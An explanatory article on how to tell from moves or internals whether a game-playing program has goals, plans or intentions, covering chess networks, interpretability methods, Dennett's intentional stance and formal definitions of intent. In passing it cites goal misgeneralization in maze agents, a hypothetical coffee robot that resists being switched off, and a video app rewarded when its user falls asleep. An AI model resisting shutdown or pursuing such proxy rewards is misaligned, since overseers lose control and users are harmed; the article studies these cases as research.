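# Behavioral criteria for attributing plans and intent to game-playing agents

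## What do "goal", "plan" and "intention" mean for a program that plays a game?

Behavioral criteria for attributing plans and intent are rules for deciding, from a game-playing program's moves, whether it pursues a goal, whether it made a given move in order to reach that goal, and whether it worked out later moves beforehand. People make such claims when they say that a chess engine wants to trade queens, or that a program in a maze is heading for the cheese. Philosophers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed conditions that a program must meet for these claims to be correct. An observer can check some of these conditions from the moves alone, and others only by looking inside the program.

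### Agents, policies and search

An agent is a system that observes a position or state and chooses a move or action. A chess program observes where the pieces stand and picks a legal move; a maze agent observes the walls, its own square and a piece of cheese, and steps up, down, left or right. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy network is a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on millions of numbers that training has adjusted) that computes a policy. It takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in one pass, without a separate program trying out the moves first.

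Many strong engines use an external search, a separate procedure that plays through possible continuations and uses the results to pick a move. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method, Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the current position, follows promising moves to a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position, and passes the evaluation back to every move that led there. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, it picks a move. Programmers can check directly whether such an engine looks ahead by printing its search tree.

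The hard case is a policy network that plays without search, and such networks play well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removed the search from the engine Leela Chess Zero and found that the network still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. In Go, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a DeepMind policy network without search won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, one of the best open-source Go programs of its day, which did search. But strong play doesn't show how a network chooses its moves. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that current searchless chess networks reach up to human master strength, and it starts from a network trained to imitate how often a search had visited each move. If such a network plays a move that looks calculated, the calculation may have happened in the search that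 produced its training data rather than during the game.

One more term. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent is supposed to be maximizing. In chess the obvious one gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and in an unfinished game one works with the expected value. For training, Schultz and colleagues turn the verdict of the engine Stockfish, measured in hundredths of a pawn (c), into a chance of winning:

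Win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

A level position gives a player 50 percent, and being behind by three pawns' worth, roughly a knight, gives 25. Giving away a knight for nothing in a level position therefore halves a player's prospects, so a program that does it on purpose attracts attention.

### A knight on g6

The following position is a simpler variant of a puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and N is a knight. It is White's turn.

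```
8   .  .  .  .  .  .  r  k
7   .  .  .  .  .  .  p  p
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   R  .  .  .  .  N  .  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  q  .  .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .

    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White is far behind, with a rook and a knight against a queen, a rook and two pawns, but can force checkmate in two moves. The knight moves from f4 to g6, which checks the king on h8 and clears the fourth rank for White's rook. The king cannot move because Black's own rook and pawns occupy g8, g7 and h7, and no piece can block a knight's check. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from a4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook attacks h7, g7 and g8 are still occupied, and no black piece can capture the rook or block the check on h5, h6 or h7.

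If a program plays the knight move and a spectator says it "gave up the knight to mate on the h-file", the spectator may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the program has checkmate as a goal. A goal is an outcome that an agent's choices tend to bring about across varied circumstances, so this claim is about many games and only incidentally about the present move. It implies nothing about the program's internal workings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way, for goal-directed behavior, and the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explicitly does not require any internal representation of a goal or "desire" to pursue it.

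The spectator may instead mean that the program played this move with the intention of mating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future (I intend to finish by Friday), intentional action (I am typing intentionally) and the intention with which someone acts (I am typing in order to finish). The third sense is the one that matters for a single chess move, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition for machine-learning systems on it. An intention in this sense is the outcome an agent chose an action to bring about, as opposed to a side effect. The knight move has several foreseeable effects: White loses a knight, Black's pawns end up one behind the other on the g-file, the h-file opens, and mate follows. If White played for mate, then White also intended to open the file, as a means,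 but the doubled pawns were a side effect.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) includes two conditions that help clarify intent. An agent must foresee a result to intend it, which rules out lucky accidents. Intent also doesn't depend on success, so a sacrifice meant to lead to mate still had that intent if it fails. Lawyers also use a broader concept, oblique intent, which includes side effects that were extremely likely. By that definition, the doubled pawns would count as intended, and we would lose the distinction between a chess move's purpose and its side effects.

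The strongest claim is that the program had a plan, meaning a sequence of future actions that it had worked out and that influenced its present choice. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) requires a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A program that computed the pawn capture and the rook move, and then chose its move by some unrelated rule, would fail the last requirement.

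Ordinary speech doesn't separate these claims, but one can easily be true when another is false. For example, a maze agent that always keeps its right hand on the wall will go through every corridor of a maze without loops, so it finds the cheese wherever the cheese is and wherever the agent starts. Reaching the cheese is a goal by the definition above, but the agent doesn't make any turn in order to reach it. If the cheese were somewhere else, the agent would follow the same route until it found it. The definition is deliberately weak because it has to cover what an observer can establish before knowing why the agent does anything, though "goal" may seem too generous a word for this case.

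Intention can also occur without a plan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can wave an arm intentionally without planning to. Similarly, a chess program might estimate its chance of winning after each legal move by evaluating the resulting position, without calculating further moves, and play the move with the highest estimate. It would choose the knight move for the sake of the win it predicts, but the rook's route to h4 would play no part in the choice. Conversely, a weak program might calculate long sequences of moves leading to checkmate and play for them, but nearly always miscalculate. That program has plans and intentions, but its choices don't tend to bring about checkmate.

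### Pattern, calculation or luck

There are at least three possible explanations for the knight move. The program may have calculated that the pawn would take the knight and the rook would then give mate. It may have learned to play the knight move whenever it sees a certain pattern, such as "king boxed into the corner, knight can reach g6, rook can reach the h-file". Jenner and colleagues give the knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) as an example of a move that a network could learn to favor from its geometry alone. Or the program may have been lucky. White has 21 legal moves in the diagram and 16 after the pawn has captured, so a program that moves at random would play the whole combination once in 336 attempts on average.

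Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out, because it does not repeat. To tell whether the program is responding to a pattern or calculating, an observer needs to choose positions more carefully. For example, the observer could add a black bishop on e7. The knight still gives check and the pawn still has to take it, but the bishop now guards h4 through f6 and g5, so White loses the rook as well as the knight. A program that calculates will stop giving up its knight in this position, while one that responds only to the pattern will continue. An edited position like this, which shows whether and how the agent's choice changes, is called a counterfactual position.

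Moves in positions that the experimenter has chosen are behavioral evidence. They can be very good evidence against a particular pattern, but they are weaker evidence for calculation, because a program that declines the sacrifice may only have learned a richer pattern, one that includes the bishop's diagonal. Each further edit rules out some patterns but leaves finer ones possible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. Bush and colleagues examined the internals of an agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban for this reason. The agent behaved as if it planned, and even did better when given extra time to compute, but other mechanisms might have produced the same behavior. Moves are the right evidence for a goal, which is defined above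 as a fact about behavior. They are weaker evidence for a plan, because a plan is partly a fact about what happened before the move.

### Looking inside

Internal evidence begins with activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally for a given input. In the version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues examined, each of the board's 64 squares has its own set of activations at each of 15 layers. An experimenter can therefore examine what the network has stored "on h4" while it is choosing a move for the knight.

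A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information out of a network's activations. For example, one might train a probe on thousands of positions to predict the square where White's move after next will land. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A network takes in three numbers and computes three activations: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number by itself. Its output copies the second activation. Given 2, 3 and 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first activation recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, even though changing that activation would not change the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to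 decoding a word from the ripples its letters make when they fall into a pond. This might be possible with the right equipment, but it would be no reason to suppose that the pond represents the word.

Ablation removes or zeroes part of a network to measure what that part contributes. In the little network, zeroing the 5 leaves the output at 9, but zeroing the 9 drops it to 0. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. With 1, 1 and 1 as input, the activations are 2, 3 and 1. Replacing the 9 in the original run with that 3 changes the output to 3, while replacing the 5 with the 2 leaves it at 9.

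In chess, the other input is a slightly altered board, such as the position with the bishop on e7. The experimenter runs the network on the original position, replaces the activations for one square with those from the altered position, and lets the run continue. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the choice depended on something in the replaced activations. Jenner and colleagues choose alterations that change the strong network's preference but hardly affect a weaker network's, so the difference is more likely to matter for calculating ahead than for an immediate evaluation of the position.

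A successful probe shows that information is present, and a successful intervention shows that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then confirm. Failures are harder to interpret. A probe may fail because it is too simple for the way the network stores the information. Barez and colleagues warn that an ablation may leave the move unchanged because the network also stores the information elsewhere. A successful probe also needs a control, since the probe might be solving the problem itself. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw Sokoban board, and these did far worse than the probes trained on the agent's activations.

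### Why games, and what a known reward leaves open

Games allow cleaner tests than most other settings. The rules are exact, so an experimenter can list every legal move and its consequences. The winning condition is known, and in many positions so is the best move. Each puzzle that Jenner and colleagues took from Lichess, for example, has one winning move and comes with the best continuation for both sides. Chess programmers have been writing look-ahead algorithms by hand for decades, so researchers have some idea of what to look for inside a trained network. Schultz and colleagues also value board games because they expose a model's inability to reason consistently about possible futures.

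The experimenter usually also knows what the agent was rewarded for in training, but that is not a safe guide to the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and competently navigated to the upper right corner. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that differs from the intended one but matched it in training. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent wanders about or gets stuck and does nothing sensible.

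The definition is behavioral. It applies when an agent earns little of the intended reward because it acts capably but appears to optimize something else. It doesn't require identifying what that something else is. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, they always placed a coin beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Both "move right" and "go to the tall wall that faces left" describe this behavior well, and the team needed further experiments before they could favor "move right".

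## When is it justified to treat a program as a rational player?

Someone playing chess against a computer can often guess its next move well without deciding whether it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) built a theory of belief and desire on this fact in *Intentional Systems*. His main example was a chess-playing computer, and he described three "stances" an opponent might take to predict its moves.

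### Three ways to predict a move

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the opponent could predict a chess move by tracing the energy through the circuits, but nobody does this because there are far too many variables. The physical stance is the right one for breakdowns, such as when a computer has no power and won't reply however good its program is.

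An opponent who takes the design stance predicts the program's moves by assuming that every part does its job and following the program's instructions step by step. The prediction doesn't depend on what the parts are made of, and it comes true unless the machine malfunctions. But Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

That leaves the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The opponent asks what the most rational move would be, given the computer's goals, its constraints and its information. Take the position with the white knight on f4 and the mate on h4:

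1. The goals are checkmate and, failing that, winning pieces.
2. The constraints are the rules and the position on the board.
3. The information is where the pieces stand, plus whatever the program can work out about the next few moves.
4. The prediction is the move that best serves those goals, given that information.

If the observer thinks the program can look ahead as far as White's next move, they should predict knight to g6. If they think it stops after Black's reply and counts the pieces, the same goals lead to a different prediction, because the sacrifice then looks like the loss of a knight. The program should instead keep the knight, perhaps by moving it to d3, where it attacks the queen. The prediction can also depend on what the program knows about its opponent. Dennett imagines a computer that may know that he can't see four moves ahead and that he has a weakness for exchanging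 knights and bishops.

Predictions like these are risky because the observer may be wrong about the program's goals or information, there may be no single best move, or the program may be better than the observer at finding the best move. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that an observer using the stance in chess can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. White has 21 legal moves in the knight position, so about two would remain.

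According to Dennett, the intentional stance is worth adopting when there is reason to think the system is well designed and the other stances are impractical. One person can use all three: the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it. With a modern policy network, anyone who has a copy can also run it and see the move. But this gives no reason for the move, and it helps little in predicting a different network that plays equally well.

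### From prediction to belief

So far this is only advice about prediction. In 1971 Dennett thought it didn't matter whether the computer "really" has beliefs, because his definition required only that ascribing beliefs to it should work. Dennett (1981) goes further in *Brainstorms*, claiming that something believes that snow is white if and only if one can predictively attribute that belief to it. By the same reasoning, all it means for a program to want checkmate is that we can reliably predict its moves by assuming it does.

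This definition sounds circular, like defining a horse as anything we correctly call a horse, but Dennett argues that it is informative as long as there is a systematic method for making the attributions and the resulting predictions succeed. He compares it to how we describe two computers with different parts as being in the same logical state, in the sense that the same abstract description correctly predicts both.

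The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the main rival view, that believing something means having a sentence-like formula for it in an internal code, standing in the right relation to the rest of the system. Dennett answers with the story of a chess program's designer who criticized a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement that the queen should come out early, and the tendency emerged from computations about other things.

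Suppose a program adds a small bonus for every square its pieces can reach. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring it out early, although no line of code mentions early queen moves. This is a good argument against requiring a program to contain an explicit sentence stating a plan before we attribute that plan to it. The program's internal structure still matters, because something has to produce the early queen moves and not every structure could. Dennett doesn't claim otherwise, and remarks that we could not think if our brains were as uniform as jelly.

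In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that even if believing is being predictable in a certain way, beliefs don't exist only in the mind of whoever does the predicting. He prints a row of five black bars as a grid of 900 dots, then adds random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the errors are few, sending the rule (ten black dots, ten white dots, and so on) with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. He calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

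We can do the same accounting for chess. Picking out one move from 21 takes about 4.4 bits, so a record of 40 such moves takes about 176. Assuming that the program wants to win can shorten this record by an amount that doesn't depend on the observer's taste. If the assumption narrows each choice to two equally likely moves, the record takes 40 bits, plus the bits needed to state the assumption and list any moves it failed to predict.

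Dennett's most elaborate example is a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbors are on, comes on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, and this computer could run a chess program. An observer could predict the grid by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method takes far less computation, but only an observer who noticed the chess game could use it.

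The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series, one using a simple rule with many errors and the other using a complicated rule with few. Both get rich, and he sees no need to call either wrong. Likewise, "it wants to win" and "it wants to win but overrates an active queen" might both be true of the same program. The second description is longer but predicts more moves.

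### A table that plays chess

The best-known objection to behavioral criteria comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether a judge could tell its typed conversation from a person's. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* recounts that Turing conceded an intelligent machine might fail the test, but held that passing was sufficient for intelligence. Block's counterexample is a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and looks up what to say. This machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it obviously would not be thinking.

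The chess version is a table that lists a good move for every position. Such a table is easy to make for tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions. A chess table would need more than 10^40 entries, but programmers have built part of one in endgame tablebases, which cover positions with seven or fewer pieces. The knight position has eight pieces, but only seven remain after the pawn takes the knight, so a program with a tablebase could then look up the mating rook move.

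The intentional stance would work on the full table too. An observer who assumed that the table wanted to win would predict its moves as well as those of any program that calculated them. One reply is that filling in the table must have taken an immense amount of calculation, so intelligence did go into the moves, only earlier. Block can agree and say that the intelligence belonged to whoever did the calculating. Dennett seems committed to the bolder reply that the table shares the beliefs of any thinking program it is equivalent to, since he holds that two robots with equivalent programs have the same beliefs even if they compute in different ways.

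People's intuitions differ on whether the table has beliefs, and it is hard to see what would settle the question. The table has no plan, because it doesn't work anything out, and this is easier to judge even for someone who accepts Dennett's account of beliefs and desires.

John Searle objects that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who use it. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. People outside think he understands the questions, but he doesn't. In Searle's chess version, the man receives symbols that, unknown to him, describe a position, and he hands back symbols that describe a move. He isn't trying to checkmate anyone, and Searle concludes that a computer running the same rules isn't trying to either.

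Dennett argues in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* that there is no evidence yet that a human champion must play in an entirely different way from a machine. Nobody, not even Garry Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain finds its moves, so its methods may be similar to those of Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997. This is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Searle, who could accept that the methods are similar and still deny that running a program is enough for meaning. If Searle is right, "the program wants to trade queens" is a figure of speech, although the program's play is the same either way.

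Other critics object that the stance applies to too many things. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes that it is colder, and therefore turns on the heating. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports that some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say they only behave like agents. Dennett's condition for adopting the stance helps answer the objection, because "it switches on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything the thermostat does and talk of its beliefs adds nothing. On this view a thermostat and a chess program differ in degree, which will not satisfy anyone who wants a sharp line.

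Block and Searle dispute only the reality of the mental states, while the thermostat objection is partly about prediction, since it concerns what the intentional stance adds to simpler methods. Irrationality threatens prediction more directly. Dennett admits that every flaw an observer discovers makes intentional predictions more cumbersome, until the design stance becomes easier to use. Predictions that succeed in familiar situations may also fail in new ones. An observer who said that Langosco and colleagues' agent wanted cheese would have predicted very well where the agent went, until the researchers moved the cheese in their mazes.

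### Why one move fits many minds

Dennett uses the example of a man standing under a tree to show that we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together. An action is evidence for either one only if we assume something about the other. The man's standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him.

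The knight move to g6 has the same problem. Each of these pairs would lead a program to play it:

| What the program wants | What it believes about the knight move |
|---|---|
| To win | The pawn must take the knight, and then the rook gives mate |
| To win | The pawn cannot legally take the knight |
| To lose | It throws away a knight for nothing |
| To give check whenever it can | From g6 the knight attacks the king |

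Seeing more of a program's moves makes it easier to infer its goal. If the program continues by moving its rook to h4, for example, it probably didn't want to lose. But we can always keep the hypothesis that it wanted to lose by changing the beliefs we attribute to it, for instance by supposing that it thought the rook move was a blunder too.

Two programs with opposite goals and opposite beliefs can play identically. Suppose a game has no draws, and let p(m) be the chance of winning that a program assigns to each move m. If the program wants to win, it plays the move with the highest p(m). Now suppose a second program wants to lose and puts the chance of winning after m at 1 − p(m). Its estimated chance of losing is then p(m). If the first program gives its best move, a knight move, a 90 percent chance of winning, the second gives that move a 90 percent chance of losing, and both play it.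 The same holds in every position, so no one could tell the programs apart by their moves, however many they saw.

We reject a description of a program if it makes the program wrong about everything. Dennett argues that a system can have beliefs only if most of them are true. Inferring goals from moves therefore always depends on an assumption about what the agent knows. This assumption is safer in games than elsewhere. A chess program receives the whole position and can make only legal moves, so there is rarely reason to suppose that it has overlooked a bishop. We can be much less certain about what it expects to happen three moves later. The problem is worse outside games. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest that for current language models the facts may not even determine a single answer about what the model believes.

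### Making the stance exact

McGregor and colleagues formalize the stance mathematically to define when a system behaves *as if* it were an agent, leaving open whether it is one. They start from a complete policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The observer therefore knows what the system would do in every situation, including ones that never arise.

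The observer then invents an environment that responds to each of the system's actions with a new observation and a hidden signal of success or no success. If the system's policy maximizes the probability of at least one success, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in this environment and as aiming at that success. The invented environment needn't resemble the real one. It represents both the system's supposed beliefs and its supposed goal, which are hard to separate.

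Suppose that an agent needs only one success. Its first step succeeds nine times out of ten and puts it in room X. Otherwise it fails and lands in room Y. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. The agent should choose B even if it knows it is probably in X, because in X it has nothing left to gain. An observer therefore can't infer from this choice that the agent thinks it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal agent can always be described as updating its beliefs on what it observes together with the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, even when it has.

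Their other results are less encouraging for detecting agents by behavior. Every system has at least one description of this kind, if only a trivial one. For example, if we suppose that the system will succeed whatever it does, any policy is optimal. Requiring an environment in which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one doesn't help, because such an environment exists for every deterministic policy (one that always responds to the same history with the same action). The observer just has to suppose that any departure from that policy would permanently ruin the system's chances. By this standard, a program that always moves its leftmost movable piece in some fixed way can be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes any other move would be fatal.

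McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They acknowledge that their framework gives no way to pick out the useful descriptions, and suspect that limits on memory and computation may provide one. *Real Patterns* suggests another way, which is to look at how much a description compresses the agent's behavior. The description of the leftmost-piece program contains a complete copy of its policy, so it compresses nothing. "It wants to win", by contrast, is a few words long and narrows down the moves in millions of positions. The useful quantity is how much a goal improves predictions of an agent's actions, which is the idea behind the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

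### Does intention require planning?

In all of these accounts, how a system came to behave as it does makes no difference. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues instead that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions, meets this condition, but supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers, does not. An image classifier, for instance, never learns to give one label in order to improve its chances with the next image.

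One of Butlin's examples is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that works without planning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a factor that can make later rewards count for less. Suppose checkmate earns 1 and everything else earns 0, γ is 1, all estimates start at 0, and the program corrects the whole error each time. In one game it happens to play the knight to g6 and then mates with the rook. The error for the rook move is 1 + 0 − 0, so its estimate rises to 1. The knight move's estimate is still 0, because the program updated it while the rook move's estimate was still 0. The next time the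 program plays the knight move, the error is 0 + 1 − 0, and that estimate also rises to 1. From then on, the program sacrifices the knight because the sacrifice led to mate, although it only compares stored numbers when it chooses the move.

Butlin thinks planning isn't sufficient for agency either, because a program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer hasn't learned anything. This would seem to exclude a traditional chess engine with handwritten rules for judging positions, the kind of machine Dennett started from. Butlin's view also excludes a network that learned by imitation to play exactly like a reinforcement learner. The two would make identical moves, but only the reinforcement learner would be an agent, so we could never tell from moves alone whether a program is an agent.

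Butlin and Block both judge a program by more than its moves, but Butlin considers how it learned them and Block considers how it produces them. In its simplest form, Q-learning stores its estimates in a table. A tic-tac-toe program that had filled in such a table by playing would be an agent for Butlin, but for Block it would presumably be one more machine that looks up its moves. Butlin accepts that, on his view, an exact replica of an adult human formed by chance would not at first be an agent. He takes the premise that agency requires learning from the philosopher Fred Dretske, although Dennett had asked why evolution or design shouldn't do just as well.

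Butlin writes about agency and doesn't say what a program intends by a particular move. Ashton and Franklin (2025) discuss intention in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. Model-free agents learn by trial and error, without a model of how their actions change the world. Ashton and Franklin compare them to people acting quickly and out of habit, and point out that philosophers often count habitual actions as intentional. They also borrow a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which doesn't mention a plan. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the action might produce it, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin argue that the reward supplies the want, and that training takes the place of the belief by making an action more probable because it has tended to produce the result.

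Ashton and Franklin themselves wonder whether this stretches "belief" too far, since such an agent can't predict what its action will do. Equating reward with desire is at least as doubtful, as the maze agent's preference for the corner over the cheese shows. "Model-free" also describes only how an agent learns, so a network may still develop something like a model during training, as the work on Sokoban and on learned look-ahead in chess suggests.

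Duff has another test, which avoids some of these problems. Under it, an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. Ashton and Franklin suggest applying the test to agents that estimate their future reward, by looking for something like disappointment. If a chess program's estimate collapses when the mate turns out to be impossible, but hardly changes when Black's pawns end up undoubled, it sacrificed the knight for the mate and the doubled pawns were a side effect. For the maze agent, the test would be whether its estimate falls when it runs past the cheese or only when something keeps it out of the corner.

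## Would the agent play differently if the outcome were already secured?

To apply Duff's test, an observer removes an effect and looks for signs that the agent has failed. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee the effect and consider whether the agent would still act the same way. In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would stop, so she intends to make them grow by watering them. More generally, an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome after some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition and restates it as the practical question of whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to happen regardless.

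### Means and side effects

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he doesn't care about the car.

```
burn?  →  insurance payment (+100)  →  Bob's utility
burn?  →  garage lost (−40)         →  Bob's utility
burn?  →  Alice's car destroyed
```

The payment is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage is worth −40, so burning the garage gives him 60 and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were going to get the payment anyway, he would leave the garage alone, because that would give him 100 instead of 60. He therefore intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, and he would still light the fire. Destroying the car was therefore a side effect, even though Bob was certain the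 fire would do it. Losing the garage was a drawback of the fire. If he were going to lose it anyway, doing nothing would give him −40 instead of 0, so he would have even more reason to burn it.

An agent also intends the means it uses to reach its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee by getting beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If someone else had already supplied the beans, the robot could skip getting them, and if nobody could switch it off, it would have no reason to resist. It therefore intends each step, although it values only the coffee.

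The test applies to a particular outcome, which may not be the one the agent hoped for. For example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. The surgeon did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would die without surgery gives it no reason to withhold the operation.

The agent's beliefs also matter. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over. An observer must therefore apply the test to the world as the agent believes it to be.

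### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues state their definition using a structural causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects that includes a decision. The diagram of Bob's garage is almost one. The agent sets the decision variable, utility variables record how much the agent gains or loses, and chance variables cover everything else. Every variable except the decision has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from its own random input. A setting is one complete choice of these random inputs. In chess, it could include whatever determines the opponent's replies. The setting and the agent's policy together determine everything that happens.

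Write π for the policy that the agent follows and E_π[ΣU] for its expected total utility under that policy. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes O in setting e if:

1. O is part of a set of outcomes Y, which may be O itself. For each outcome in Y there is a set of settings in which we guarantee it, and e is one of these settings for every outcome in O. Call the whole collection of settings W.
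2. For some alternative policy π̂ that the agent could have followed, E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU(Y_π|W)].
3. Condition 2 fails if we leave anything out of Y or W.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative, π̂, if, in the settings in W, the variables in Y took the values they would have had under π. For Bob, the left side is 60 and the right side, with the payment guaranteed, is 100. If the inequality holds, the outcomes in Y are enough to explain why the agent preferred π to π̂.

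Y can contain several outcomes because agents often have several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, so giving leaves her 8 ahead. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would leave her only 6 ahead, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping her money would leave her 12 ahead, so she would not give. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three, although none passes the simple test in which only one outcome is guaranteed.

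The donation also signs Alice up for a newsletter. If we could make Y as large as we liked, we could add the newsletter to any of these pairs and the inequality would still hold. Condition 3 prevents this, because the inequality also holds without the newsletter.

The set of settings, W, must be minimal for a similar reason. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits the minefield anyway. The spy wanted this to happen but didn't cause it. In those settings the submarine would have hit the minefield whatever the spy signaled, so guaranteeing the hit changes nothing and the smallest W leaves them out.

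An observer must also decide which alternatives to consider, because that can change which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), whose *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* is the basis for this definition, give the example of a philanthropist who can pay for 5 schools and 4 clinics, or for 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1, and either option costs 1. The philanthropist chooses the first option, for a total of 8. If 5 schools were guaranteed anyway, the second option would give 9 and the philanthropist would switch, so the schools alone explain the choice and the clinics are not intended. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the philanthropist would switch only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so both are intended. Chess has no move that amounts to doing nothing, so the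 observer has to name the moves that the chess program rejected.

### What changed from the earlier definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has two steps. The first uses much the same test to identify the variables that the agent acted in order to affect. The second identifies the value of the variable that the agent intended, which they take to be the best one it considered possible. This works for the surgeon, who acted to affect whether the patient lived and whose best possible result was survival.

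The earlier definition of intent can go wrong when luck can produce a better result than the agent's own efforts. Suppose a chess program can force a draw by checking the enemy king indefinitely, and every other move loses. In one game in a hundred, the opponent's connection fails and the program wins regardless of its moves. The program gives the checks. Because a win is the best possible result, the definition implies that the program intended to win through a failed connection and did not intend to draw.

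Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both verdicts. If a win is worth 1 and a draw ½, giving the checks is worth 0.99 × ½ + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. If we guarantee the draw in the games where the connection holds, any other move is also worth 0.505, so the program intended the draw. It did not intend the win, because the win doesn't depend on its move. Their example is an app that recommends videos and scores best when its user falls asleep with the app running.

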